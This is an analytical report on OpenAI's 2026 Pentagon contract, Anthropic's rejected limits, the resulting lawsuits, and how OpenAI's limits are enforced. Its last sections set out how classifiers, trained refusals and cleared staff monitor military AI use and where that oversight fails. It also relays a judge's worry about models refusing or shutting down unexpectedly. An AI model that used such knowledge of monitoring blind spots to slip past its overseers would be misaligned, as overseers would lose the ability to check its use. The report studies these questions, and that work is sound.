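OpenAI's communication did not improve much. Mulligan had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the contract, but on Tuesday she told a questioner that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the whole document. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, suggested that OpenAI might either know its red lines were "fake" and have written the contract for publicity, or understand the contract differently from the Pentagon, which would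 suggest that it had not negotiated skilfully. He did not mention a third possibility, that the contract was sound and OpenAI explained it badly, and outsiders could not tell which was true without the full text.

Altman held another all-hands on Tuesday 3 March. He told employees that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon uses its technology, and that their opinions of particular military actions would carry no weight, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reported his hope that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He was frank about the arrangement, but this would have been more useful to employees before OpenAI signed.

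### Whether the quick correction excuses the haste

OpenAI deserves some credit for the amendment. In three days, it got the Pentagon to accept stricter wording on the point that worried critics most, even though the Pentagon had just cut off another supplier in a dispute over the same point.

OpenAI might not have achieved as much by deliberating longer in February, because announcing early may have given it more leverage than another month of private talks. Anthropic had negotiated for weeks without getting a binding promise on commercial data. OpenAI got new wording on the same issue after a weekend of public anger, when the Pentagon had already broken with Anthropic and losing a second supplier would have hurt it. This counts against the view that haste produced bad terms. But nobody at OpenAI has claimed to have planned it this way, and it would be a reckless plan, since a company usually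 has less power to change a contract after signing it.

Outsiders found the gap that OpenAI later corrected within a day or two, using only a few published paragraphs, so an internal review could have found it before Friday. OpenAI had taken its time over a military contract when it was worried about its staff, spending months on GenAI.mil. This time it relied on critics to check the contract, and they could check only the parts it chose to publish.

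OpenAI quickly amended the contract's surveillance terms but left the weapons terms unchanged, so the correction covered only one of Kalinowski's two subjects. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance language a significant improvement, but said it "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to". In his Monday post, Altman promised to work through the unresolved safety questions "slowly, with the DoW", according to Capacity.

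Kalinowski announced her resignation five days after the amendment. By then Altman had publicly admitted that OpenAI had rushed, so the two agreed on that point. He had called it a "good learning experience" for higher-stakes decisions in the future, but she thought the stakes were already too high for OpenAI to learn that way.

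## What OpenAI's contract says

OpenAI has published eight sentences of its contract for classified networks, about 260 words. Six appeared on 28 February in the company's defence of the deal, and it added two on 2 March after critics complained about the surveillance terms. The rest is secret. The Intercept asked both sides for the full contract, but neither provided it, and the government blacked out much of what it released in response to the outlet's lawsuit.

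A definition or priority clause elsewhere in the contract could change what the published extracts mean. But OpenAI chose these extracts to reassure people, so the unpublished text probably doesn't contain much stronger limits on use.

### The permission

The published text first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". That use must be consistent with "applicable law", "operational requirements" and "well-established" safety and oversight protocols.

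In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the contract lawyer Luke Versweyveld concluded that these qualifications restrict almost nothing. They explained that "applicable law" only repeats "lawful", and that operational requirements are whatever the Pentagon's operations require. They knew of no established safety protocols for this technology and thought it would be hard to argue that the military could not write its own.

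They are mostly right. The term "well-established" might stop the Pentagon from writing a lax protocol just before it needed one, but the extracts don't identify the protocols or give OpenAI a part in choosing them.

### Weapons and other high-stakes decisions

Under the weapons clause, the model "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not apply and the Pentagon can rely on the general permission.

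Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, objected that the relevant safeguard is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which he said Hegseth "can change at will". His comment appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. Even unchanged, the directive does not require a person to approve every attack.

The same sentence stops the model from taking over other "high-stakes decisions" that need "approval by a human decisionmaker", but again only if the same kinds of outside rule already require that approval. OpenAI states the matching red line as no "high-stakes automated decisions" and gives "social credit" systems, which score people on their behaviour, as an example. If a Pentagon office had the model score people's loyalty and acted on the scores automatically, and no law or policy required a person to sign off, it would cross OpenAI's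 red line without breaching the clause. Critics paid this clause little attention, although the gap between it and the red line is at least as wide as the one on weapons.

The paragraph ends by stating that, "Per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of the directive that creates no new obligation. A court might read it more favorably to OpenAI, as a binding duty, since the parties had little reason to include a rule that neither had to follow. But even a binding duty to test AI in these systems implies that the Pentagon may use it there. Testing checks whether a system works as intended, so a weapon with no human in control could pass.

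OpenAI's main reply on weapons is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, whereas the contract covers only models running in data centres. This argument does not depend on the weapons clause.

### Intelligence and law enforcement

For "intelligence activities", the contract requires "any handling of private information" to comply with a list of authorities. They differ a good deal in how easily the government can change them:

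- The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. Changing its text takes a constitutional amendment, though courts can reinterpret it.
- The National Security Act of 1947 set up the modern intelligence system, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) regulates electronic spying for foreign intelligence. Congress can amend both.
- Executive Order 12333 sets rules for the intelligence agencies. A president can rewrite it alone.
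- Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose" complete the list. The Pentagon can rewrite these itself.

The published text misnames FISA as the "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act", and the March amendment calls it the "FISA Act". These errors wouldn't confuse a court, but they are consistent with Altman's admission that OpenAI had rushed.

The next sentence of the February text comes closest to banning mass surveillance. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* noted that any single constraint would arguably take the monitoring outside this ban. Rozenshtein asked about "slightly constrained" surveillance of private information, and about unconstrained surveillance of public information.

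The ban also ends with the phrase "as consistent with these authorities", which could mean either that the listed authorities already forbid such monitoring or that the ban covers only monitoring that they forbid. Transformer adopted the second, narrower reading, under which the ban adds nothing to existing law.

OpenAI replied that the clause is stricter than it looks. Its spokesperson Kate Waters told The Verge that the system could not "collect or analyze Americans' data in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way" (Field, 2026, *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*). Her wording is much clearer than the contract's, but the word "bulk" does not appear in the published clauses. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told The Verge that words such as "generalized" and "open-ended" left OpenAI's leaders room to manoeuvre and did not amount to a complete prohibition.

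Boaz Barak, the OpenAI safety researcher, maintained that the Pentagon shared the company's interpretation. According to Transformer, he could not point to a clause when asked where the agreement contained it. A shared understanding can matter in a contract dispute, but OpenAI would have to prove that it existed. If both sides agreed, they could easily have put the interpretation in writing, and they did write down something close to it within days.

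The last of the February sentences bars use of the model for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act or "other applicable law" permits it. The act generally prevents the military from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. The clause therefore lets troops use the model to help with any law enforcement they may legally carry out, such as making arrests during a riot if a statute allows it.

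### The sentences added on 2 March

The amendment is better than the earlier wording. Its main sentence bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance" of U.S. persons and nationals, and drops the words "unconstrained" and "private". In a second sentence, "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people. That sentence also covers the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

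The main sentence of the surveillance ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and then names the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, found it unclear whether this opening limits the ban or merely reinforces it. Tillipman leaned towards the view that it ties the ban to laws that the Pentagon interprets. In that case, the contract would forbid only surveillance that is already illegal.

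The companion sentence provides a good argument against that reading. The government can legally buy a lot of personal data, so the amendment's reference to commercially acquired information would be nearly pointless if it banned only illegal surveillance. Courts generally prefer a reading that leaves no part of a contract redundant. This isn't conclusive, but OpenAI has a stronger case here than on any of the February clauses.

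The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" are harder to defend. Tillipman warned that the Pentagon might argue that the ban covers only purposeful monitoring of Americans, not information about them that turns up during a broader task. Without a definition of domestic surveillance that includes such information, she wrote, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". The head of Howard's law firm was surprised that the clause did not extend to recklessness or negligence, which are easier to prove than intent.

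In comments included in Mowshowitz's post *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer would get round the wording. Such a lawyer would exploit surveillance law's narrow definition of "surveillance", and would ask why the parties wrote "the Department understands" when "This limitation prohibits" would have been stronger. Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But he also credited the amendment with going beyond current law on commercial data, provided the Pentagon applies it in good faith.

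The phrase "The Department understands" may help OpenAI because it puts the Pentagon's own interpretation in writing, which Barak could not produce for the February text. The Pentagon would have some trouble disowning that interpretation later. Altman wrote on X, in a post that Axios quoted, that OpenAI wanted to make the protection of Americans "especially clear". He and the company do not appear to have answered the complaints about the word "intentionally" or the missing definitions.

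### The exclusion of the NSA

When OpenAI announced the amendment, it also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies were excluded, but it gave no contract wording for the exclusion. The company wrote only that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that agencies "like the NSA" would not use the services. Rozenshtein told The Intercept that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract, not in a tweet. Carson said he did not believe the contract contained the provision, because it would keep the model from being used for urgent intelligence work during the war with Iran.

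OpenAI wrote that serving these agencies would require "a new agreement", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". A modification may be easy to obtain, since OpenAI negotiated its move onto classified networks in three days by amending an existing contract. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

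The scope of the exclusion is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous contributors, counts the NSA as one of nine intelligence agencies in the Pentagon. The phrase "like the NSA" presumably covers all nine. But military commands also have intelligence staff who belong to none of these agencies, which may be why the contract still needs rules for "intelligence activities".

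If the exclusion is binding, it could be one of the most useful limits in the deal. Whether it applies depends on who is using the model, so nobody has to decide whether a query counts as surveillance or whether the analyst intended surveillance. Unfortunately, this is the limit whose wording OpenAI has not published.

### The red lines beside the clauses

OpenAI states its three red lines without exceptions, but the published contract clauses are more conditional. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans repeated the red lines to The Intercept, again without exceptions, and added that they "are also reflected in our signed agreement".

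| OpenAI's red line | The published clauses | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No "mass domestic surveillance" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information (February); no intentional "domestic surveillance" of U.S. persons and nationals (March) | Whether the monitoring is unconstrained, or the surveillance intentional, and perhaps whether the law already forbids it |
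| No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where a rule requires human control | Whether a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No "high-stakes automated decisions" | No taking over of high-stakes decisions that require human approval | Whether one of the same authorities requires a person to approve the decision |

OpenAI wrote on 28 February that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that its exclusion from lawful use "was made explicit in our contract". The published clauses do not contain the phrase "mass domestic surveillance". The sentence added by the March amendment is stricter than the red line in one respect, because it does not require the surveillance to be "mass" and so can protect a single person. The gap between OpenAI's summary and the amended clauses is therefore much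 smaller for surveillance than for weapons or automated decisions.

OpenAI can fairly answer that it never relied on the contract alone. Its published answers also cite existing law, its safety stack, its cleared staff and the restriction to data centres, and it says it is confident that all of these together will keep the red lines from being crossed. But Evans was specifically describing the signed agreement. A clause with a large exception might still "reflect" a red line, but most readers would have taken Evans to mean that the contract prohibits these uses outright.

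### Limits borrowed from existing law

Most of the published text gives the Pentagon a broad permission, then limits it by reference to laws and policies that already apply. Field quoted a source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations who thought every line came down to whether a use was "technically legal". A Trump administration official likewise described the deal as flowing from "the touchstone of 'all lawful use'", so the government and OpenAI's critics read it similarly.

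Limits borrowed from Pentagon policy still have some value, because under this contract OpenAI could treat some breaches of them as violations of the agreement. An outside company usually has no grounds to complain when the Pentagon breaks its own policies. But Charlie Bullock, who praised the March amendment, pointed out that the Pentagon can change its policy whenever it wants. In a comment on the February text, quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, he said the Pentagon's obligation to follow that policy was the only real restriction he found beyond obeying the law.

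The other weakness is that the Pentagon is the first to interpret what is lawful. Tillipman argued that a contractor's remedies usually come too late to matter.

OpenAI's leaders defended the pattern on principle. Altman wrote that the company was "generally quite comfortable with the laws of the US" and that people should be "terrified of a private company deciding on what is and isn't ethical". Mulligan argued that the critics wanted to "have it both ways". She reasoned that if the government cannot be trusted to interpret the law, it cannot be trusted to honour a contractual red line either. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise very critical of the deal, called this an excellent point.

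Mulligan is right about officials who are willing to break rules, but the dispute was largely about conduct that is legal, or that the Pentagon's lawyers sincerely believe is legal. A flat ban on such conduct will stop an honest official. If the contract bans it only where the law already does, the same official will go ahead without violating the contract.

### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

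OpenAI anticipated the objection that limits based on law can weaken when the law changes. It claims in its published answers that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep to current standards even if they are later relaxed. If that were right, Hegseth would not gain any new freedom to use OpenAI's models by rewriting a directive.

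The best support for this in the published wording is the date attached to Directive 3000.09. Mowshowitz could see an argument that the date ties the contract to the 2023 version. However, the date appears only in the sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. Even if the testing rule stayed as it was in 2023, Hegseth could drop a requirement for human control, and the clause would then cover fewer cases.

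The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" do not help OpenAI, because they are part of the statutes' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and nobody suggests the contract revives the original text. The remaining references are open-ended: "applicable law", "applicable DoD directives", "other applicable law", and an executive order cited without a date.

During the public question session on X, someone asked Mulligan whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the Pentagon acts. She replied that OpenAI had "intended it to mean" the law at signing. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that it shared this intention, and one side's intention alone is weak evidence of what a contract means.

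Howard and Versweyveld concluded that Mulligan was mistaken. They argued that a reference to lawful purposes means, by default, the law in force when the parties perform the contract. Parties can instead include a "freezing clause", which applies only the laws in force on the signing date. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the experts they asked could not recall one in US government procurement. The published extracts of OpenAI's contract do not contain a freezing clause. An expert named Jain similarly told Fortune (2026) that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies later.

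Howard and Versweyveld also relied on old Supreme Court cases, which are less decisive. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had promised an injured couple free travel for life. Congress later banned free passes, and the court held that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. That law prohibited what the contract required, whereas OpenAI fears a new law or policy that permits what its contract was supposed to forbid. The Pentagon could keep a stricter promise to OpenAI without breaking such a law, just as a driver who has promised to stay below 50 can still do so after the speed limit rises to 70.

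Another of their cases, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), helps OpenAI a little. Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished it. The court accepted that Congress could change the law but held the government liable for breaking its promise. The government can therefore agree to bear the cost of a legal change, but the published language does not show that the Pentagon agreed to do so.

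Altman does not seem to have relied on a freeze either. During the question session, someone asked him what OpenAI would do if the government produced a memo declaring mass domestic surveillance legal. He answered that OpenAI would refuse because such surveillance is unconstitutional. If a constitutional amendment made it legal, he said, "Maybe I would quit my job." If the contract fixed the law as it stood in February 2026, he could have replied that the Pentagon would still be bound by that law.

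The full text may contain a freezing clause, though OpenAI would have had strong reason to publish it when people asked. A simpler protection is to write a limit out in full so that it doesn't depend on another rule. The parties partly did this in March for commercially acquired data, but they have published nothing comparable for weapons. Even a freezing clause would preserve only the wording of the rules. As Field pointed out, agencies have gained new powers by reinterpreting unchanged laws, and the Pentagon's lawyers could do the same with a 2023 directive.

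## What Anthropic demanded and why the Pentagon refused

Anthropic asked for a contract that ruled out two uses of Claude, even where the law and other rules allowed them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named both uses in a public statement on 26 February 2026, the day before Hegseth's deadline, and gave a different reason for each.

### The two exceptions

The first was mass domestic surveillance, which Amodei called "incompatible with democratic values". He objected that some of it is legal, because lawmakers wrote the rules before AI could turn scattered, purchased records into profiles of individual people. A promise to obey the law therefore did little to address this concern.

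The second was fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets by themselves. He did not object to these in principle, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense". But he thought today's best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to control them. He also doubted that, without proper oversight, such weapons could match the judgement of trained troops, and wrote that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today".

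A more reliable Claude would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the one to surveillance, because it would also do that job better. In private, though, Anthropic also raised reliability as a concern about surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it told the Pentagon that using Claude for surveillance might mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

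A supplier is not obviously the right judge of its product's reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon in an email of 15 January that his proposals came from knowing how Anthropic's models behave and fail, and that he was not "second-guessing" its expertise in running operations. Anthropic trained the models, so this is a reasonable argument, but an aircraft maker also knows how fast its plane can safely fly, and it usually just tells the air force the limit without asking for a contract that forbids pilots to exceed it. Amodei answered publicly that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put troops and civilians at risk.

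### What Anthropic accepted

Anthropic was willing to do extensive military work. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon and other agencies already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make autonomous systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

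Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026, it permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. When the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic drop all its restrictions, the company agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping two.

Amodei said that, to his knowledge, these two restrictions had never held up the military's use of Claude. The court record mostly supports him. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force, and the government produced no evidence that they had disrupted an operation.

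### The wording in dispute

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing it, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted the same permission with two explicit exceptions.

On 26 February, Anthropic said that new contract language from the Pentagon "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use, as Toropin and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*. No press account appears to quote that language, so outsiders cannot check this. Anthropic's description would be fair if the Pentagon had offered only to respect existing law, because that promise adds nothing to a clause that already allows only lawful uses.

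In the talks on 27 February, Michael was pressing for access to bulk commercial data on Americans, Amodei's main example of surveillance that is legal but dangerous. If the Pentagon did not count the analysis of purchased records as surveillance, a contract could have banned "mass surveillance" and still allowed what Amodei was most worried about.

This may be why Anthropic saw virtually no progress while Michael, less than a week later, thought the two sides were "very close". They probably disagreed over only a few words, but a few words can decide whether a ban covers any legal conduct, and Anthropic was asking for one that did.

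### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon said it did not intend either use. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The Pentagon also had its own directive on autonomous weapons. In its view, Anthropic was demanding protection against uses that the rules already prevented or controlled.

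A clause can cause trouble even if the Pentagon never meant to do what it forbids. Someone has to decide whether a search is "mass" surveillance or a weapon is "fully" autonomous, perhaps in the middle of an operation. If the company and the commander disagree, the company may claim a breach and stop supplying the model. Agreeing to the clause would also have made it harder for the Pentagon to refuse similar ones to its other suppliers.

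Hegseth objected mainly to giving a supplier a veto over lawful military decisions. When he met Anthropic's executives on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns "understandable", but told them that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Two days later, Parnell wrote that the Pentagon would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" on which it ran its operations.

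The best evidence for this charge comes from a meeting on 4 December. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to a red line. The court correctly treated this as an offer to relax the policy. But an officer who needed the exception during an attack would have had to call Anthropic for permission. Commanders could have planned around a flat ban, even though it would have been stricter.

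Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. This is much weaker evidence, because Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted against Anthropic that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

Anthropic also could not have enforced a veto remotely. The government did not dispute that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The company could still end the agreement or withhold its next model. In February that was a serious threat, because Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. That gave Hegseth good reason to want a second supplier, regardless of his view of the two exceptions.

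The claim that the law already governs both uses is less convincing. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei wrote that some of it is legal. They probably meant different things by the term. If so, the Pentagon could sincerely disclaim mass surveillance and still buy the location records of millions of Americans. The Pentagon's own lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful. Toropin and O'Brien noted that Hegseth had fired the top Army and Air Force lawyers in February 2025 without explanation, and had said he wanted lawyers who "don't exist to attempt to be roadblocks".

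### Whether a company should set the limits

Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds, writing on 27 February that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Altman made a similar argument when he defended OpenAI's deal.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, later made a more careful version of the argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. But some people who distrust the Pentagon also dislike companies deciding such things. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept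 it was "a worrying development" that private corporations could make decisions about warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including decisions about the guardrails on a state's military use of AI.

They have a point. Voters didn't elect Amodei and can't remove him, and a future head of Anthropic might want limits that are much less popular than these two. A military that had to fit its operations around several companies' ethical limits would be hard to run and to hold to account.

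However, "elected government" can mean Congress as well as the Pentagon. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to the dispute by calling for "strong, binding AI governance mechanisms" from Congress. If Congress passed such a law, any use it banned would automatically fall outside "all lawful purposes." Where Congress has not acted, that phrase leaves the decision to the Pentagon, and Congress has not settled either of Amodei's questions.

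A company that refuses to sell on certain terms is also not governing anyone, as long as the government can buy elsewhere. Thayer accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". Amodei had offered to do that, promising to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms, but it does not by itself justify what the government did next.

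### The penalties

Trump's order of 27 February cut Anthropic off from every federal agency. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on non-defence work. The narrower formal designation that followed excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. Within days the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs were ending their use of Claude. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

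Three days before these orders, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that he might have used to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that this threat contradicted the other one, since it treated Claude as essential to national security while the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. The contradiction later counted heavily against the government in court.

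### The lawsuits

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 provision on military procurement, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
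| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge blocked the measures for the time being. | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the designation. |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had complained in his memorandum justifying the designation that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.

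She also decided that Hegseth had misused the statute. Congress wrote it for cases where "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. In the California court, the government dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

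The government insisted that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin doubted this because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and kept negotiating after the designation. She also noted reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. Another part of the department was apparently removing Anthropic's technology at the same time.

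The judges in Washington were more deferential and refused to suspend the designation in April, partly because they did not want to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

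In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to consider it unreliable.

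Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of supply-chain risk the statute covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Katsas's argument is better than the one the government abandoned in California. A model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse at a bad moment even though Anthropic has no remote access to it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". But every large language model is unpredictable in this way, including OpenAI's, so this is a poor reason to blacklist only Anthropic. The Pentagon could respond by testing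 its models carefully or keeping more than one supplier.

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so even her ruling gave Anthropic no right to a contract on its own terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon in December 2026

Anthropic has won one case and lost the other, and the Pentagon still treats it as a supply-chain risk. Michael was right when he said after Lin's ruling that the company was still designated, because the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from Trump's government-wide ban and from Hegseth's order to military contractors. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal, but there seems to be no public report that it has.

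On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. They do not appear to have decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that they would probably agree. Morse relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are not many, but a divided panel and a conflicting ruling in California also improve Anthropic's chances of a rehearing.

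A court victory might come too late to restore much of Anthropic's Pentagon business. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of that month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Vincent (2026) reported the same schedule in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

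The administration has also tried to prevent a similar dispute with another supplier. Constantin reports that a presidential memorandum in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. That could affect OpenAI if it wanted to tighten its safeguards during a conflict.

### What the two companies disagreed about

OpenAI and Anthropic named the same two red lines but disagreed about whether a contract should forbid uses that the law allows. Anthropic thought a contract must do so, at least for surveillance, because it considered the law out of date. OpenAI accepted limits that mostly followed existing law, and its March amendment moved towards Anthropic's position only on surveillance.

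OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about how much protection a company can get from its own software. OpenAI relied heavily on its safety stack. In a memo to his staff on 27 February, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about it "straight up lies". He wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to a rival, so it is not a careful technical assessment. Anthropic's own safeguard, a contractual ban, was weak in a different way because the company could not check whether officials obeyed it.

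It is odd that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's approach and rejected Anthropic's. OpenAI said it had kept full discretion over trained refusals and classifiers, either of which can make a model stop working during a battle, while a contract clause cannot. If Hegseth mainly feared that a model would fail at a critical moment, he should have worried more about OpenAI's safety stack than about Anthropic's two extra clauses. He may have cared more about the principle that no supplier could tell the military what it may lawfully do. Or the Pentagon may have expected to persuade OpenAI to provide a model that seldom refused.

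## The released contract papers and how the limits are enforced

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that seldom refused, and OpenAI says it turned the request down. This matters because a model trained to refuse can stop a forbidden use even when nobody at OpenAI knows about it, and OpenAI may know very little about how its model is used on a classified network.

The people most likely to notice a breach of OpenAI's limits work for the Pentagon, and they may not feel free to report it. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could raise such a problem "without the Defense Secretary moving them around". OpenAI therefore needs its own ways to detect and respond to a breach. The ones it has named are its right to terminate the agreement, its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances, and its safety stack, which includes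 classifiers it can update.

| Means | What it can observe | Who controls it | What OpenAI has not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The request and any documents that come with it | OpenAI, which trains the model | Whether anyone at OpenAI learns of a refusal |
| Classifiers | Prompts and answers | OpenAI, by its own account | Who reads the results, and how updates reach a classified network |
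| Cleared engineers and researchers | The work of the teams they help, and perhaps logs | OpenAI employs them, but the government grants their clearances | How many there are, what they may see and whom they may tell |
| Termination | Nothing by itself | OpenAI, on terms it has not published | What counts as a violation, and whether OpenAI must keep working during a dispute |

### The safety stack

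OpenAI wrote that its setup would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". On a classified network, this requires either cleared OpenAI staff to read the flagged prompts inside the network or the Pentagon to let some record of them out. Anthropic's monitoring tool for Claude Gov produced risk scores that Anthropic could not see, so a company that supplies a classifier does not automatically get this access.

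Classifiers alone can't verify that the limits are being followed, because even a complete log would leave a lot out. If an officer asks the model to rank forty vehicles by how likely they are to carry missiles, the request and the ranking don't show whether anyone will look at the images before firing. Similarly, a list of phone coordinates doesn't show whether the Pentagon bought them or obtained them with a warrant. Classifiers are better at catching crude or repeated misuse, such as thousands of requests for profiles of people with American addresses.

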